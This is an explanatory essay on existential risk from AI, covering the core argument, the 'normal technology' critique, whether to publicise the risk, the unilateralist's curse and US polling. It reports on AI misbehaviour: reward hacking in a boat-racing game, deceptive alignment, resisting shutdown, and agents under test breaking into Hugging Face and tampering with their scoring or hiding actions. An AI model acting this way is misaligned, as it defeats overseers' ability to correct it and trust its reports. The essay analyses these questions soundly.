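# Why the public and AI researchers find speculative AI risk hard to engage with, and the dilemma of publicising it

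## What the risk claim says and why it is called speculative

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The title of his article began with the word "Speculations". Some well-known scientists now believe the risk is real. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

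Many people who hear the risk claim neither reject it nor act on it, and many AI researchers rank it below other worries. Those who want it taken seriously disagree about whether to publicise it. Publicity might bring researchers, money and political support, but it might also attract weak commentary, put scientists off and discredit the subject. Whether to publicise the claim depends partly on what it says and on what people mean when they call it speculative.

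Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary and surveys often give none. Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than humans in nearly every respect that matters. The word has also been used more loosely since September 2026, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would now say "super intelligence" for AI in general (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*), so a headline about superintelligence may be about an ordinary chatbot. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A misaligned system acts against that intent even though it works as built and nobody means any harm.

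### The argument, step by step

Critics have attacked each of the argument's four steps. The main statement of the opposing view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

**AI may come to exceed human ability.** Programs already do so in narrow fields. In his talk *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen gives the example of Ke Jie, one of the strongest human players of the board game Go, who called the program AlphaGo Master a "God of Go". People who expect AI to surpass humans in every field often point to recursive self-improvement as a mechanism, in which AI does AI research and the better AI that results does the research faster. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity, because any system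 solves some problems well and others badly, and that a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replies, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that the argument needs only the common-sense ranking by which later models are more intelligent than earlier ones, and that at some point the models will surpass people. This answers the objection about the meaning of "intelligence", but Pinker's point about experiment is harder to answer, since a drug trial on human patients takes time however clever its designer is.

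**Its goals may differ from ours.** Designers cannot write down everything they want. In one case, developers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the same few targets instead of finishing the race. The standard thought experiment imagines an AI with the goal of making paperclips, which takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor find this implausible because of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because someone had asked for them quickly, its owners would stop using it long before they let it run a factory.

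**It may resist correction.** Being switched off or given a new goal would hinder a system in pursuing almost any goal it already has, so a capable planner would favour plans that avoid both. For the same reason, a system might behave well under test and badly once it has enough power to get away with it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem and point out that defenders have advantages: they can look inside the system, use other AI to catch it, and put further safeguards downstream of it. Perhaps the deepest disagreement between the camps is over how much those advantages would help against a system cleverer than its examiners. Nielsen doubts that anyone would get to use the off switch. He notes that society could not easily turn off Facebook either, because powerful interests grow up around a technology that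 works.

**The existential claim is that people could lose control of AI irreversibly.** With most technologies, people respond to problems as they arise. Nielsen grants that this has worked for thousands of innovations, but it requires people to still be in charge after an accident. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by the Hindustan Times in *‘Significant loss of control’*, asked how people retain power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. The term "loss of control" can also describe a temporary problem. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel used it for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which could include an afternoon's loss of control on one company's servers.

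Each step presupposes the ones before it, so modest differences at each step multiply into a large difference overall. Suppose one person gives each of the four steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, and another gives each 50%. The first person's overall estimate is about 66% and the second's is about 6%. Someone who gives each step 10% arrives at one in ten thousand. These figures are only an illustration, but they help explain why sincere people publish estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

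Nielsen thinks this usual account emphasises the wrong thing. He worries about the power that superintelligence would confer, whoever wielded it. If some cheap and easily made technology could end humanity (he calls it a "recipe for ruin"), then AI that speeds up all of science might find it, and a perfectly obedient AI might give it to a doomsday cult. Developers can train models to refuse such requests, but others can undo the training. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. The point matters for public debate because many people find a rogue machine implausible and so dismiss existential risk from AI altogether.

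### Three senses of "speculative"

Some proponents of the risk claim also call it speculative. The philosopher Toby Ord rated AI the largest of the existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020), but called the case for it the most speculative in the book. People use the word in at least three senses, and each needs a separate answer.

In the simplest sense, a risk is speculative if it has never happened before. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from records of past ones, but there are no such records for AI takeovers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that, unlike in poker, there is no precise model for calculating the odds. They regard a figure like Hinton's as a personal judgement expressed as a number. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when they can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), nobody can even complete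 that list for frontier AI.

The claim is speculative in a second sense because its support is mostly argument. Nielsen, who believes the claim, says that the field is still at the "toy model stage", and compares it with climate science in the early twentieth century. Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, both leading scientists, disagreed about whether human emissions could warm the planet because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus formed in the 1980s and 1990s. The parallel is only partly encouraging, because physicists can model the atmosphere in detail, whereas the behaviour of something much more intelligent than its modellers is, as Nielsen admits, intrinsically hard to predict.

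Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to define this second sense precisely. They call a risk speculative when people do not know whether its true size is zero and more research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurement resolved the question. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category. Nuclear war is different in their view, because the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and further measurement cannot remove it.

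The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes the distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that forecasts of nuclear war are also uncertain. The middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The group also worries that calling a risk speculative leads people to treat great uncertainty as evidence of safety, as it thinks some commentators did in March 2020 when they declined to worry about COVID-19 because a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. It concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

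The critics have a fair point about coherence, since the difference looks like one of degree, but they are less fair about neglect. Astronomers measured the speculative risk from YR4 rather than ignoring it. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to make reducing uncertainty a first-rate goal of AI policy, though they oppose drastic restrictions based on the argument alone.

The third sense is about timing. A danger may be real but so far off that preparing for it now would be guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the current situation to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could sensibly have thought about an industrial world but trying to predict computers would have been futile.

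### What had changed by late 2026

The charge of speculation has weakened most on timing, although forecasts still range widely. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. In 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think in decades and have declined to attach probabilities to dates. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. Forecasters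 on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Current AI capabilities are less open to interpretation. In May 2026 Google said that a few dozen AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, wrote with three colleagues that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, and that it had not checked whether the agents had copied existing work. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. Because they are declared sceptics, this concession is stronger evidence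 than the company's announcement. It supports the first step of the argument but does not establish it, since writing a well-documented type of program is far from exceeding people in nearly everything.

The middle steps of the claim also rely less on argument than they did. Researchers had observed some deception in leading models by 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the software platform Hugging Face, and some of them tried to interfere with their own scoring or conceal what they were doing (The Indian Express, *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*). Investigators can therefore now study unintended goals and evasion of oversight in logs, but whether these problems get worse as systems improve is still a matter of inference. Many people in AI safety expect that they will. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology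 view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between that community and the cybersecurity profession.

There is still no past instance of an irreversible AI failure, and nobody can estimate how often one would occur from a record of small failures. More small failures would not change this. Only an irreversible failure would, and everybody wants to avoid that.

### The "normal technology" view

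Narayanan and Kapoor think AI matters, even though they call it a "normal" technology. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that the word does not mean mundane or predictable. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets their view as allowing for something very like AGI over the next few decades, and concludes that "normal" is the wrong word.

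Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the delay between an invention and its effects. Better AI methods have to become products, people have to adopt the products, and organisations have to reorganise around them. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that superintelligence is a useful concept. They argue that what matters is power over the environment, and that people acting with AI will have as much of it as AI does. As a test of their view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

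The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users determine the pace of adoption, even if hospitals are cautious. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should. More importantly, an AI company can use its newest model for AI research immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks come mainly from deployment and much less from development. The Hugging Face break-in does not fit this view well, because it happened during a company's internal tests.

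The two views also lead to some opposite policies. If superintelligence is coming, it makes sense to confine powerful AI to a few closely watched developers. If AI is normal technology, that policy concentrates power and creates single points of failure. A government would do better to spread capable systems widely and strengthen society's defences. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle the disagreement, so people outside the field will probably have to respond without an expert consensus.

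### Three questions about the response

Arguments about that response tend to mix three questions. One is why so many people do not engage with the claim. Nielsen suggests this is because the idea is strange, thinking about mass death is unpleasant, and people without training in biology or computer security cannot easily tell which scenarios are serious. He adds that AI's benefits will be visible first, so those who worry will seem wrong for some time. These are psychological conjectures that polls and experiments can test.

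Nielsen complains that much writing on his own side has been bombastic or alarmist, and that some of it presents a plausible story as fact. A reader who has seen only that kind of writing has not yet judged the more careful versions of the claim.

The answers to the other two questions do not settle whether publicity helps or harms. A campaign could do a great deal of good without persuading most of the public, if it reached a few hundred able researchers or a handful of legislators. Even a campaign that won wide agreement could do harm by driving away scientists needed to work on the problem or by rushing governments into a race for the technology.

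## The case for publicity and the case against it

Publicising AI risk can mean anything from writing a bestseller to talking privately with a senator. Most people who argue about whether to do it already accept that the risk is real, and they disagree mainly about how others will react. Much of the dispute is therefore empirical, although part of it is ethical and part depends on when advanced AI will arrive, which nobody knows.

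### The case for speaking out

The political argument is that governments will not impose expensive rules on a profitable industry unless many voters or officials want them. One of its main proponents is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies AI risk. In 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book against the race to superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement to the book, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares reports that various officials in Washington share his concerns but can do little until far more officials in America and abroad join them.

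Governments regulate many technical matters that the public never thinks about, such as the design of aircraft parts, so the case for publicity is stronger for some policies than for others. A legislature might bring in a reporting requirement quietly, but it is hard to imagine governments agreeing to ban superintelligence without public demand. Political scientists can measure how far public opinion moves AI policy.

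The argument about recruitment is simpler, since nobody can choose to work on a problem without having heard of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in the Cold Takes post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* that very few people understand the most important ideas about AI. He argued that a little more awareness could snowball, partly because people find the subject too weird to bring up until somebody else does. He would also like alignment research to have the same prestige as other useful science. This premise is also empirical, but it supports mass publicity less than it may seem to, because a talk to fifty doctoral students might produce more researchers than a television appearance.

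The third argument is about honesty. Some people who fear extinction prefer to talk about job losses, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use, because listeners find these easier to believe. Soares thinks this backfires because people are good at noticing insincerity, and an argument tends to sound slightly off when the speaker privately considers it secondary. Even when such an argument persuades, it leads to the wrong remedy, since a law against deepfakes does nothing about superintelligence. He also thinks there is too little time to start with familiar worries and work up to extinction.

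Soares believes the softening is unnecessary anyway. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner at which guests who were worried about AI said only that it might help Iran make nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares cannot share the details of such dinners, and he admits that people tell him officials just say what they think their supporters want to hear.

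He has better evidence in the responses to his book, which he and Yudkowsky sent to possible endorsers before publication, including about seven national security professionals. Five of these gave strong praise, one said he had no time, and one, the retired general Jack Shanahan, recommended taking precautions but remained sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately. The praise shows that a blunt message does not always repel serious people. But it is weak evidence about the general public, and an endorser need not accept a book's conclusion. The refusals from people in AI also matter, because opponents of publicity worry most about alienating AI researchers.

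Soares and a friend who helped to write SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, drew opposite lessons from its failure, which shows how hard it is to learn from experience. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to name extinction explicitly and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. His friend concluded that this advice had been wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought it had been right. Senator Ted Cruz had complained that regulation would set America behind China, and J. D. Vance, later the vice-president, had said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares inferred that politicians had taken the bill for ordinary industrial regulation. He thought this was reasonable, because he saw the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, and nobody who expected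 everyone to die would ask for those.

Soares concedes that the episode fits both views. His friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements but still doubted that a bolder bill would have done better, because being frank might not have worked in 2023 even if it works in 2025.

Candour also does not require anyone to repeat MIRI's message, since someone who puts the risk at 10% is being candid when she says so. Soares says that courage concerns the content of what people say, not their tone, and he accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. His argument is a good reason for people to say what they believe, but not a reason to adopt his view of the risk.

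### Objections and replies

After a wave of public warnings in 2023, some people who took the risk seriously began to worry that the warnings had drawn attention too early. If dangerous AI were still twenty years away, the public would spend many of those years seeing useful products and ordinary harms but no catastrophe. Politicians who spoke up would be embarrassed, and advocates would have the least credibility when the danger became real. People would remember the warnings as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that many now regard, fairly or not, as a failed prophecy of collapse.

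If AI products become more impressive and seem harmless, the warnings would look foolish. This weakens the reply that continued progress will stop people from concluding that the subject was a fad. Karnofsky describes how this could happen. After some alarming incidents, developers train their systems to stop misbehaving, the incidents become rarer, and people decide that the problem has gone away. In this scenario, the systems have actually learned to misbehave only when nobody can catch or stop them.

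By late 2026 the Hugging Face break-in had made it harder to say that nothing had happened, but it was very far from a catastrophe. Some warnings also give a date, such as Jacob Coxon's that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and people will call them false if the date passes without a catastrophe. Advocates can reduce this risk by saying that they don't know when superintelligence will arrive and that preparation will take a long time anyway, although journalists may leave that part out. Soares answers instead that time may well be short and a delayed warning could come too late. Researchers can study how people respond to failed predictions, but the force of the objection also depends heavily on when superintelligence will arrive, which no survey can settle.

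Stigma is a more immediate worry. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Information Hazards* (2011), some topics attract crackpots, so serious academics may avoid them for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. Those who work on them anyway may suffer undeserved damage to their reputations, and society loses the work of the most capable people who stay away. Others may stay but choose elaborate mathematics or expensive equipment, which crackpots find hard to imitate, even if simpler methods would teach them more. Publicity could make all of this worse if it draws in more bad commentary. People who fear this often cite cryonics and molecular nanotechnology as examples.

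Soares replies that believers cause some of the stigma themselves, because listeners are more likely to treat a worry as shameful if the speaker seems embarrassed by it. He suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers in the field do not. Nobody could have asked that question so confidently in 2011. It probably works better on politicians than on AI researchers, who can name eminent colleagues on the other side. Silence may not protect the field either, because if careful people say nothing in public, the public will hear only the crackpots. Surveys and interviews can show whether AI researchers do avoid the subject, and why.

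The issue might also become partisan. Once voters associate a cause with one party, many supporters of the other party will reject it whatever its merits. Cruz and Vance, both Republicans, were criticising the sort of regulation that a Democratic legislature had passed. But a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, so party loyalty cannot explain the veto. Vance later read *AI 2027*, and an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends concluded that Vance was determined to race, while Soares was pleased that he had engaged with the question. Polls taken over several years would show whether the parties are moving apart on the issue.

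The last objection is that talking about dangerous AI may encourage people to build it. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Someone who wants to cause harm has many methods to choose from, and defenders who constantly talk about one of them help him narrow the search. If a government concentrates its public discussion on defence against viruses, for example, an enemy may infer that viruses are a promising weapon. Drawing attention to facts can increase the danger even when anyone could find them in a library.

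The hazard is a little different with AI, because most AI developers do not want to harm anyone. Karnofsky asks his readers to imagine persuading a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The second point matters only if the friend accepts the first, which is also easier to understand. He may therefore grasp only the first and decide that his country must build powerful AI before its rivals do. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several significant cases, which he does not name, and he worries about it most with national security officials. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", according to Transformer's *Book Review*.

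Karnofsky does not agree that raising awareness has done more harm than good. He wants people to hear the second point too, especially that a misaligned AI would endanger whoever built it, so winning the race would not protect them. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire. Peter Wright's dull memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Attention hazards also shrink as an idea becomes familiar. The objection to publicity must have been much stronger when few investors or governments took AGI seriously than in 2026, when they already knew that AI was powerful without hearing it from safety campaigners.

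### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, but they show which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose that a field is deciding whether to run a publicity campaign. If the campaign goes well, it brings in 10 extra researchers a year for 2 years, a gain of 20. If it discredits the field, it costs 5 researchers a year for 10 years, a loss of 50. Let *q* be the chance of discredit. The expected change in the number of researchers is

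20 × (1 − *q*) − 50 × *q* = 20 − 70*q*.

The campaign breaks even when *q*, the chance of discredit, is 20/70, or about 29%. If *q* is 20%, the field can expect to gain 6 researchers by going ahead, and if it is 40%, to lose 8.

Now suppose the stigma would last only 2 years. The loss falls from 50 to 10, and the break-even chance rises to 20/30, or about 67%. Two people could agree that the chance of discredit is 40% and still disagree about the campaign if only one of them expects the stigma to fade quickly.

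The date of superintelligence matters in a similar way. If the stigma would last 10 years but superintelligence will arrive in 3, and new researchers can't help after that, then only the first 3 years of losses count.

| Assumption | Gain if it goes well | Loss if it discredits the field | Break-even chance of discredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma lasts 10 years | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Stigma lasts 2 years | 20 | 10 | 67% |
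| Stigma lasts 10 years, but only the first 3 matter | 20 | 15 | 57% |

Someone who expects superintelligence soon should therefore accept a much larger risk of being discredited than someone who expects it in the 2050s. This difference in timelines may explain part of the disagreement between MIRI and more cautious advocates, even where they agree about how the public and scientists would react.

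The example is too simple. It counts only researchers, although a campaign might drive away some scientists and still win over a legislature. It also assumes that nothing changes if the field stays quiet. But other people will talk about AI risk regardless, and if they discredit it, the field will lose researchers even if it stays quiet.

### The unilateralist's curse

The example also treats the field as making one decision, but any group can go public without asking the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this creates a problem even when everybody means well. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and nearly all chose not to. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few rabbits could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, which multiplied and became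 the country's most hated pest.

When several people or groups can each act alone, the one with the most favourable view of the action decides for everyone. If there are *N* of them, and each has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose that publicity would be a mistake, and that 10 groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring it. The chance that all 10 stay quiet is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes public is about 65%.

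No group in this example is selfish or biased, and the average of their opinions may be excellent. But the outcome depends on the most optimistic opinion, and the more groups there are, the more optimistic that opinion is likely to be. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Similarly, a group considering publicity can ask what it would think if it knew that every other group had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues worked out how cautious an agent should be in a simple model, where the true values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and each agent's estimate has a random error of the same size. If only one agent can act, it should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero.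 If there are two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1.

Real groups can rarely put a number on the value of a campaign, so voting is easier. If the 10 groups in the example voted and went public only if at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistaken campaign would fall from 65% to about 1 in 6,800. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that groups would abide by the result but could still say they disagreed with it.

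The 65% figure depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. People who work on AI risk read the same blogs and go to the same conferences, and if all 10 groups always made the same mistakes, the chance of a mistake would be only 10%. These shared influences also make voting less useful, because a majority whose members copied one another is not much wiser than one person. The figure also depends on one group being enough to do the damage. That is true of publishing a secret, but one clumsy campaign might do very little to a field's reputation.

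The philosopher Stuart Armstrong thinks society often controls the curse without anyone having to reason about it. His *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The chemist should pass it on, because later testing exists to find such problems. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but society benefits from people trying them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protections are missing, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and he notes that future AI combines all three.

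He is writing mainly about people who release technologies, and warning about technologies is different. Nobody has to approve a warning before it is published, but critics can attack it afterwards. If each failed campaign embarrassed only the group that ran it, AI risk advocates could try many messages and learn which ones worked, much as businesses learn from each other's failures. But the public may not distinguish between the groups, and then one group's mistake would harm them all.

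Critics object that this reasoning can excuse almost any silence. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that people cite the curse when they want to stop someone from acting. Many people in history were right to defy the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues raise the problem themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The papers revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. The three philosophers reply that people may remember successful acts of defiance better than failures, and that outsiders might deserve a vote too. They also accept that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons, in which case the curse could have done some good.

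The curse works in the other direction too. Suppose that publicity would be wise, that all 10 groups must agree before any speaks, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one group blocks the campaign is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld agreed to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he remained in the underworld. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*, another LessWrong post, makes the same point in its title.

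The curse is therefore a reason to consult other people, not a reason to prefer silence over speech. The LessWrong critic advises arguing about the specific harms an action might do, which seems right for publicity because its possible harms are fairly easy to name. Who gets consulted also matters, because the model assumes that everyone wants the common good, and an AI company has commercial reasons to prefer that the public not hear certain warnings.

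### Four ways of going about it

Most people in this debate favour something between complete silence and unlimited publicity. They usually choose among four approaches, which differ in their audience and in how much they reveal.

Expert-first outreach means persuading researchers and officials, mostly in private or through academic papers, before trying to reach the public. It helps with the worry about stigma, because scientists meet the careful version of the claim first. In his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander describes "incrementalists" who hope that a moderate manner will keep them on good terms with universities, industry and government. This approach can find recruits, but it is slow and cannot produce much public demand. It also does not avoid the attention hazard, because the national security officials who most worry Karnofsky are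 among the first experts anyone would want to brief.

Broad campaigns target voters. Karnofsky distrusts slogans such as "AI is the biggest deal ever!", which he thinks could do more harm than good, if only by making important ideas annoying. He wants listeners to understand the subject well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed conversation. A mass campaign could hardly achieve that, but it may not need to, since voters can support clean-air laws without knowing any chemistry. Still, voters who don't understand AI risk may support the wrong policy. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, argues that making AI risk more prominent isn't always good, because the details matter.

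Advocates who lead with present harms, such as fraud, biased algorithms or lost jobs, can point to problems people already see. This protects them against the charge of false alarm and wins allies among researchers who study those harms and often resent talk of extinction. Some remedies serve both causes, including independent testing of AI systems and legal liability for the companies that make them. Soares accepts that there is some overlap, but he doubts that efforts aimed at other problems will happen to produce an adequate response to superintelligence. Karnofsky worries that people who have heard only about the easily understood dangers may relax once those seem to be under control. There is nothing dishonest in this approach for someone who really is more worried about present harms, so Soares's complaint does not apply to them.

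Full candour means saying everything one believes, including the parts that sound extreme. Leahy and Gabe, who defend it, describe the reasoning they most often hear against it. Someone thinks that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but infeasible, so she argues for something milder. She avoids outright lies but keeps quiet about her real view in case it makes people take the milder proposal less seriously. This reasoning can be self-fulfilling. If everyone who privately wants a halt asks for something else, politicians will conclude that no serious person wants one, and a halt will remain infeasible. A commenter on their post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, was not convinced that tactical silence counts as lying, which is a disagreement about ethics that experiments can't resolve.

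The harm that candour can do depends on what the speaker believes. In the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that promoting Yudkowsky and Soares's view could lead people to neglect easier ways of reducing the risk, or to concentrate AI development so heavily that a takeover by misaligned AI becomes more likely. People could also give up if they think only a decades-long international ban would work and don't expect one to happen. He is agnostic about whether the overall effect is good or bad, and he does not think the danger of defeatism justifies misleading anyone.

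The best approach depends on the policy someone wants and how much time there is. If the field mainly needs a few hundred more researchers over twenty years, expert-first outreach has the most to offer and stigma is the main thing to avoid. If the goal is an international ban within five years, private conversations will not be enough, and people will not support a ban unless someone has told them what it is for. But advocates should be a little suspicious of their own preferences. Alexander observes that the incrementalists and MIRI both say what they honestly believe, and that each also happens to think its own message is better public relations.

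## What polls show about the public

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. Pollsters call the priority people give an issue its "salience", which is separate from whether they believe in it. On these figures, belief in the risk is fairly common in America, but its salience is very low.

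Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were also hardly more likely than other voters to rank it as a top issue. If 27% expected extinction and 25% expected it without ranking AI highly, then about 2% expected it and ranked AI highly. That is roughly one in 14 of the voters who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of other voters, though rounding makes these figures imprecise.

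The headline's "don't care" goes too far. Voters could name only two issues, and someone who is behind on the rent and worried about a war may well put AI third. The Argument also doesn't mention a time limit in the extinction question, and a voter who expects extinction in 500 years has little reason to rank it above the price of food.

### AI's rank among other problems

Other polls suggest that voters are mostly concerned with other issues. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, published by the polling company Gallup on 29 October, Saad (2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. In 2025 Gallup asked people in more than 100 countries to name the top issue facing their nation. About a third of Americans named politics and government, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup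 polling shows* (2026), and about a third of younger Americans named the economy or the cost of living.

Even when polls ask about human extinction, people rank AI below several other threats. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. About 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. AI came last of the five specific threats, behind asteroids and pandemics. In August 2025, the polling company YouGov let 1,128 American citizens choose up to three causes. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. The two polls can't show how much worry about AI changed, because the second allowed up to three choices instead of one. YouGov found similar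 results across several Western countries, where 9–16% of people put AI among their three likeliest causes and 53–65% chose nuclear war.

A low rank on such a list doesn't necessarily mean that people are indifferent to AI risk. Someone who thinks nuclear war has a 15% chance of ending humanity and AI a 10% chance would pick nuclear war but still think AI extremely dangerous. Rethink Priorities therefore also asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI. About 72% said a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more.

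People show a similar gap over AI's more ordinary harms. In March 2026, 70% of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned about their own. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% thought it was that risky for the average American. So whatever keeps people from worrying about extinction may not be specific to extinction. Experiments can test the possible causes better than polls can.

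However, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

### Why the figures for belief run from 9% to 73%

The share of Americans who appear to take the extinction claim seriously depends heavily on the question. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second poll under the same title, released on 30 September. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, the research firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great the risk was. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and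 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens both how likely AI was to end the human race and how concerned they were about it.

| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
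| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | AI is at least somewhat likely to end the human race | 44% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that AI will do so | 46% |
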